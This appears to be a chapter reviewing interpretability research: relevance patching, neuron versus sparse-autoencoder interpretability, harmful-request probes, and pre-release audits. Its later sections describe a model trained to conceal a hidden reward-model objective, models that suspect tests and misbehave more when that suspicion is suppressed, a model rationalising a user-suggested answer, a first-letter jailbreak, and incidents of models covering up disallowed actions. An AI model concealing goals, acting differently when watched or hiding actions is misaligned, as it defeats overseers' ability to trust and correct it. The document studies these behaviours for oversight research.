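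*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which needs only one gradient computation. The method treats some nonlinear parts of the model as constants, fixed at their values on the current input, and computes the gradient of this simplified model. The constants include the attention weights and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream.

RelP also simplifies the nonlinear function inside each neuron. Llama uses SiLU, which multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28, σ(x) is 0.22 and the result is −0.28. This is the lowest point of the curve, so the gradient is zero and predicts that changing x will have no effect. But changing x to 0 raises the result to 0. RelP keeps σ(x) fixed at 0.22 and predicts a rise of 0.22 × 1.28 = 0.28, which is correct. (The prediction is exact only when the new input is 0.)

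Another correction deals with gated layers, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers. If these are 3 and 4, the product is 12. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 3 × 4 and 4 × 3, which add up to 24, twice the product. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to 12.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching in eight models, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's improvement over gradients was generally largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

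Arora and colleagues independently developed the same method and applied it to single neurons. With it, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement benchmark. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help SAEs on the residual stream. The comparison favored SAEs in one respect, because an SAE circuit could include reconstruction errors as ordinary nodes even though they have no interpretation.

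RelP is not always better than simpler methods. On a benchmark for finding circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers in Llama, it had the same average error as a method based on ordinary gradients.

### State capitals in Llama

The researchers then tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had studied the Dallas question in Claude with a cross-layer transcoder. RelP selected 257 neurons for that question, after the researchers had excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were active in every dataset at many token positions.

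They picked 23 of the 257 neurons for their especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in earlier work based on text that activates each neuron. The 23 fell into six groups that matched those in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by factors between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. They also varied one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal strength. On most of the 50 questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model therefore seems to identify the state first and then its capital.

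The steering results are good evidence that these neurons matter, but the match with Claude is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers knew the six groups in advance and chose 23 neurons that fit them, leaving 234 without a role in the account. Some of the 23 fit only loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

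### Neurons on benchmarks made for SAEs

A neuron can matter to a circuit without being easy to interpret. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by running neurons through SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. For one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B they report:

| | automated explanations | detecting concepts | feature absorption (lower is better) | separating correlated concepts |
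|--|--|--|--|--|
| SAE | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.087 | 0.170 |
| transcoder | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.025 | 0.104 |
| all neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.000 | 0.041 |
| ten most active neurons | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have only a very limited advantage. But neurons with random weights also scored fairly well, and they detected concepts better than the ten most active trained neurons did. Similar scores may therefore mainly mean that these tests don't separate good units from bad ones. The ten most active neurons explain only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, so their good explanation score applies to a small part of what the layer does.

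One researcher also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from, and saw no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the SAE latents and 23 of the transcoder latents. Most of the transcoder's advantage came from latents that respond to superficial patterns, such as a particular word. Neurons were nearly as interpretable as SAE latents here, but mostly because few of either were interpretable.

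In the same layer, 66% of the transcoder's latents had output directions unlike those of any neuron. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had split the neurons' functions into simpler parts or learned features that the model does not use.

### How many neurons have one job

The estimates from autumn 2026 are much higher. Cammarata's figure of roughly 90% for Qwen3-32B comes from counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because they add opposite vectors to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in the agreement circuits looks polysemantic as a whole, but its negative pole has a recognisable role, marking plural subjects in English. Its positive pole responds, less cleanly, to Spanish and Portuguese verb forms.

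In Cammarata's preliminary audits, another 7% or so of poles had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations the auditor considers and what counts as one job. In small samples limited to strong activations, about 97% of poles were free of arbitrary mixtures.

Cammarata attributes many of the seemingly unrelated jobs that a neuron does to how it developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history explains the combination, but it also shows how flexible the idea of one job is, because an auditor who accepts enough intermediate links could connect almost any two inputs. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, announced an independent labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

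Cammarata blames the messy neurons in early image models on their architecture. When he retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements but the same size and training data, the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet, another early image model, more completely and understandably than neurons did. That result is evidence against using neurons to explain every model, but it does not contradict Cammarata's claim about newer architectures.

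Labels are more convincing if they predict what a neuron will do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Cammarata's companion paper, used AI agents to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, as it did for learned latents. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The paper still finds some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

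Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama promotes the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its inputs seem unrelated and its automatic description does not mention John, but its output has a single meaning. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare.

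They found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of sampled contributions, which can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90% because that figure is a share of poles. The finding also depends on the Jacobian lens, which they used to read a neuron's output as words. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt this average, and they propose an improved version of the lens.

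### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues also found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs few of its neurons at a time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

When inneratom-ai applied the same limit on extra loss to 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

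| family | sizes | neurons needed per token |
|--|--|--|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The percentage for Goodfire's model also leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together instead of layer by layer.

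These numbers make it doubtful that an analyst could read everything a model does on a token. They are consistent with the 200-neuron agreement circuits, because choosing between two verb forms is a tiny part of predicting text.

### What the agreement circuits leave out

The agreement task is an unusually favourable test. The right answer depends only on whether a noun is singular or plural, and the benchmark compares just two forms of one verb. Writing an argument or planning an attack has no comparable pair of answers. The ablated neurons take their average values over sentences of the same kind, so they can still supply what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons therefore only have to supply what varies between the sentences.

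The count of 200 also excludes attention. The attention layers, which have to carry the noun's number to the verb's position, keep running when the researchers ablate neurons. RelP treats attention weights as constants, so, like attribution graphs with frozen attention, it assigns no attribution to a neuron that matters only by changing where a head attends.

Understanding each neuron in a circuit is not enough to understand the computation. Arora and colleagues tested the connections between the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to follow. The individual neurons can also be hard to interpret. For sentences with a noun between the subject and the verb, the high-scoring neurons include some that track whether a noun is plural, but also one whose automatic description mentions chemical production. The researchers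 acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better descriptions and principled ways to group neurons.

Mean ablation and the completeness test both use fixed removals. An adversarial search like the one that broke Goodfire's six-part princess circuit might show that the agreement circuits also depend on neurons outside them.

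Nobody knows how well the descriptions hold up on unusual inputs either, though an overseer would most need reliable descriptions on such inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that Goodfire's results depend on the texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying gibberish, attacks on a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

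Neurons have one clear advantage over learned dictionaries because they are part of the model itself and so leave no reconstruction error. An analyst may still misunderstand what a neuron does.

### What is left for superposition

If an MLP layer stored more features than it has neurons, some neurons would have to help represent several features. Finding that nearly every neuron has a single function would therefore be evidence against heavy superposition among them. Cammarata also disputes the best-known example of superposition. In 2019, he and Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

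Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons that write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Their output directions have to overlap, even if each neuron has a clear function. The virtual weights between neurons therefore include interference, so an analyst can't read the circuit from the weights alone. Arora and colleagues have to estimate the connections again for each input.

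A concept can also be spread across many neurons even if each neuron has only one job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent something related to the fact. This could happen without superposition, because several understandable neurons could each supply part of the answer. But an analyst looking for a particular fact or intention still has to find the right combination of neurons, which labels for single neurons don't identify.

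## Performance on safety tasks

An overseer cares less about whether latents or neurons are a model's true parts than about whether they help catch problems. SAEs have done poorly at detecting things the overseer already knows to look for, such as requests for help with a crime. They have done somewhat better at finding problems when something may be wrong with the model but nobody knows what.

### Detecting harmful requests

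The usual detector for a known concept is a linear probe, a classifier trained on activation vectors that people have labelled. It computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the activation vector and w and b are learned, and it flags inputs with a high score. A probe needs labelled examples but no dictionary, and it is very cheap to run.

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares SAEs with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. These include requests disguised by jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A linear probe can use every dimension of x, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few SAE latents to rely on the main concepts and so cope better with unfamiliar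 prompts.

They drew the unfamiliar prompts from different datasets and also changed the disguises:

| | training prompts | unfamiliar prompts |
|--|--|--|
| number | 4,046 | 3,850 |
| jailbreaks on harmful requests | four, including role-play | two others |
| harmless tasks on harmful-looking text | count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | repeat it in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |

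The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE latent could fit the training set. With about 20 latents, a probe classified familiar prompts well but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction had an AUROC 0.002 lower than one trained on x on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe trained on the reconstruction ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, compared with at most one in 1,000 for the probe trained on x. An overseer who tested only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

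Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes in conditions where ordinary probes might perform poorly: few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes to choose from did not consistently improve on the ordinary probes alone. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks. Developers of sparse methods mostly compare them by reconstruction at a given L0, so their rankings may be of little help in choosing a method for oversight.

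Linear probes don't always transfer well either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for a model's internal representation of whether a question can be answered. Residual stream probes beat SAE latents on data like their training data, but both gave mixed results on four other datasets. Goodfire, which built SAE probes to detect personal data for Rakuten, argues that most tests may underestimate SAEs because they use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. That is a fair criticism of some tests, but the DeepMind study used test data that differed considerably from its training data, and Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately included wrong labels.

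SAEs have also done badly at steering, which means changing a model's activations as it runs so that its output contains a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) used a language model to rate whether each output contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. However, an overseer can't always rely on a prompt. For example, telling a model that it is not being tested might make it suspect a test.

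### Whether probing is a fair test

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations for their result, including that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, or that it has one the SAE failed to learn. They see either as evidence against SAEs as a practical tool, because a linear probe did find a useful direction.

Marks, who had used SAE latents to trace sparse feature circuits, disputed this in a discussion of the study. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse score, but that a large gap suggests the SAEs did not find the right concepts. He added that his team had lost confidence for many reasons,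 including feature absorption and failures on other tasks.

Another commenter suggested that the model's concept might differ slightly from the one defined by human labels. A probe trained on those labels would find the human version, while an SAE might find the version the model uses. Researchers could test this by using both methods to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. The DeepMind test deliberately ignored refusals and kept the label "harmful" even when a jailbreak succeeded, so its results can't show whether the commenter is right.

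Marks also sees a use for SAEs between detection and discovery, when people know that a model relies on the wrong thing but have no labelled data that isolates it. He and his colleagues had faced this situation when they removed gender-related latents from a classifier of professions. But someone later got good results on that task just by deleting gendered words from the text, which made Marks less confident that the method would work on harder cases.

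### Searching for a hidden objective

SAEs have been more useful for finding things nobody was looking for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. They corrected this and similar flaws before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe.

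*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a more demanding test of discovery, in which Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share, such as liking recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditors had to discover that the model was trying to please reward models, not just notice individual preferences.

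Three teams, with SAEs among their tools, found the model's objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. This shows that access to a model's internals and training data helps, but it does not show how much the SAEs contributed. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which looks up training documents by meaning, was a good baseline in this game.

Later experiments with AI agents as auditors suggest that the SAE may have worked partly as a search engine. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes earlier work in which agents could find the objective with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data lacked the invented documents.

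Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, then compared SAEs with a tool that has no latents at all. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector h and writes a short text about it. The second sees only the text and predicts the vector, which we can call ĥ. Training lowers the error

‖h − ĥ‖²

as it does for an SAE, but the information has to pass through a few paragraphs of text instead of a few active latents. The trained versions explained 60–80% of the variance in h. Nothing in this loss requires the text to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalised large departures from that starting point.

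They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text and gave them to agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| training data the agent could search | SAE | NLA |
|--|--|--|
| none | no reliable benefit | agents could find the objective |
| all of it | no reliable benefit | agents succeeded more often |
| only the part containing the invented documents | no reliable benefit | no benefit, because searching already worked well |

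The SAE had latents for particular quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting reward models. That idea is rare in ordinary text, and SAEs are most likely to miss rare features. The NLA's two halves began as copies of the audited model, so their weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. An auditor of a real model could use the same advantage, but the result does not show that text is a better format than latents when both start from the same information. The NLA also did not help agents find significantly more of the model's individual quirks.

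### Audits before release

Developers now use interpretability when they assess a model before release, often to check whether the model detects that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it detects a test could be dangerous in use. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on his approach. During misalignment tests, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When the researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved more often in some tests.

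As with harmful intent, researchers don't need a sparse dictionary for this kind of intervention once they know which concept they want. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers recorded the model's activations on two matching prompts, only one of which said that the model was being tested. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and used the difference to strengthen or weaken its suspicion of being tested.

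NLAs can also reveal a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied one to 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the resulting texts mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, they counted 2 of 50 transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, as expected if the measure tracks the model's suspicion.

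The rate is better suited to comparing tests than to establishing that a model suspects nothing. It is not the probability that the model believes it is being tested. In an evaluation involving blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a very long response.

The texts also contain errors. For example, an NLA's text for a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated over neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They therefore treat the texts as leads and check them by other means.

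One such lead explained why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When the model replied in Russian to one prompt, the NLA's texts suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. These examples confirm the diagnosis even if some of the NLA's sentences were inaccurate.

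### Safety uses of methods aimed at computation

Attribution graphs can show how a model reached an answer, which neither a probe nor an NLA does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* includes several cases relevant to safety. In one, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involves multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and suggests that the answer is 4. The model writes that the cosine is about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. These written steps look like an ordinary calculation, but the graph traces the 0.8 back to the user's suggestion. The model had divided 4 by 5 to get an intermediate value that would lead to the suggested answer.

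Another case is a jailbreak that hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words. According to the graph, the model assembled the letters without first representing the dangerous request as a whole, so nothing triggered a refusal until it had written the word. Lindsey and colleagues also studied the model from the auditing game. Latents for reward-model biases were active at the marker that begins the assistant's turn, even in conversations unrelated to those biases. This suggests that training made the objective part of how the model represents the assistant.

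These graphs suggest specific mechanisms, but they don't show that an overseer needs attribution graphs to find them. The researchers already knew the hidden objective when they drew those graphs. For the cosine, an overseer could change the suggested answer and see whether the model's stated value changes with it. None of these cases compares attribution graphs with a test like that, whereas SAEs were compared with linear probes. Attribution graphs also failed on the disguised request for malware, where error nodes hid what had triggered the refusal. So far their clearest practical use is to check what other methods suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them, along with steering and training data, to check suggestions from NLAs.

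The main experiments on the other methods aimed at computation provide little evidence about safety. Those on Jacobian SAEs and weight decomposition used small models not trained to refuse requests or pursue a concealed objective, so these behaviours could not be studied in them. Lindsey and colleagues tested mixtures of linear transforms on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they measured accuracy and readability, not performance on a safety task. The emoticon edit comes closest to a practical use of weight decomposition, but a well-trained LoRA performed better.

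### Anthropic's change of priorities

The DeepMind team deprioritized basic research on SAEs in 2025. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's broader move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could tackle directly and measure its progress on.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later, in December 2026. Its main aim had been to decompose models fully into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote that the team had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction.

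One reason is that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Besides Anthropic's own finding about Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have already caused incidents that need explaining, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context led it to act.

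Tools that translate activations into text suit this work because an investigator can read their output directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Lindsey also sees a more urgent need to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. He says they can catch problems that other monitoring misses but are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

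That caution fits the evidence from NLAs. An investigator with a suspicious transcript can check a false lead and discard it. But when a monitor scanning millions of conversations misses something, the mistake goes uncorrected because nobody looks at the conversations it did not flag.

### The case for a full explanation

Marks doubts that exhaustive and highly accurate explanations would be much more useful than approximate ones. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague version should be useful already. The Russian-language case supports his view, since an imprecise text was enough for the researchers to find the faulty data.

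Approximate explanations are harder to use for ruling out a problem than for finding one. Many people valued SAEs as a step towards what Marks calls "enumerative safety", which requires a complete and faithful account of the model's computation. Feature absorption and reconstruction error matter much less to an investigator who only wants clues, but they are serious obstacles to enumerative safety because the dictionary could leave out a dangerous feature.

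Cammarata argues that the ambitious goal now looks more achievable. If most neurons in large models are already understandable, researchers can study the network directly, without first training a substitute to untangle it. He proposes using AI agents to run many experiments on neurons and circuits. The work would still be enormous, because a large model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons to process a single token.

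Another argument is that testing alone can't rule out rare disasters. Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one request in a million. The chance that 100,000 random tests include no failure is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

so the model would probably pass. A service with a billion requests a day would then have about a thousand such failures daily.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hopes to reduce the risk of catastrophic failure. Researchers there would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to improve an algorithm that estimates how the model behaves. The algorithm would estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and further training would reduce that estimate. The algorithm could make the estimate without any examples of the failure, because it would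 work from facts about the procedure the model has learned.

This plan needs a better explanation than any of the sparse methods has produced, because an error in the explanation could hide the failure it is meant to predict. But a person does not need to be able to read every part of the explanation, as long as an algorithm can use it. Sparsity would then matter only if it made the estimate more accurate or reduced the computation needed. Winer presents the plan as a hope. It also requires a description of the inputs the model will receive, which is difficult to provide when some of them come from attackers.
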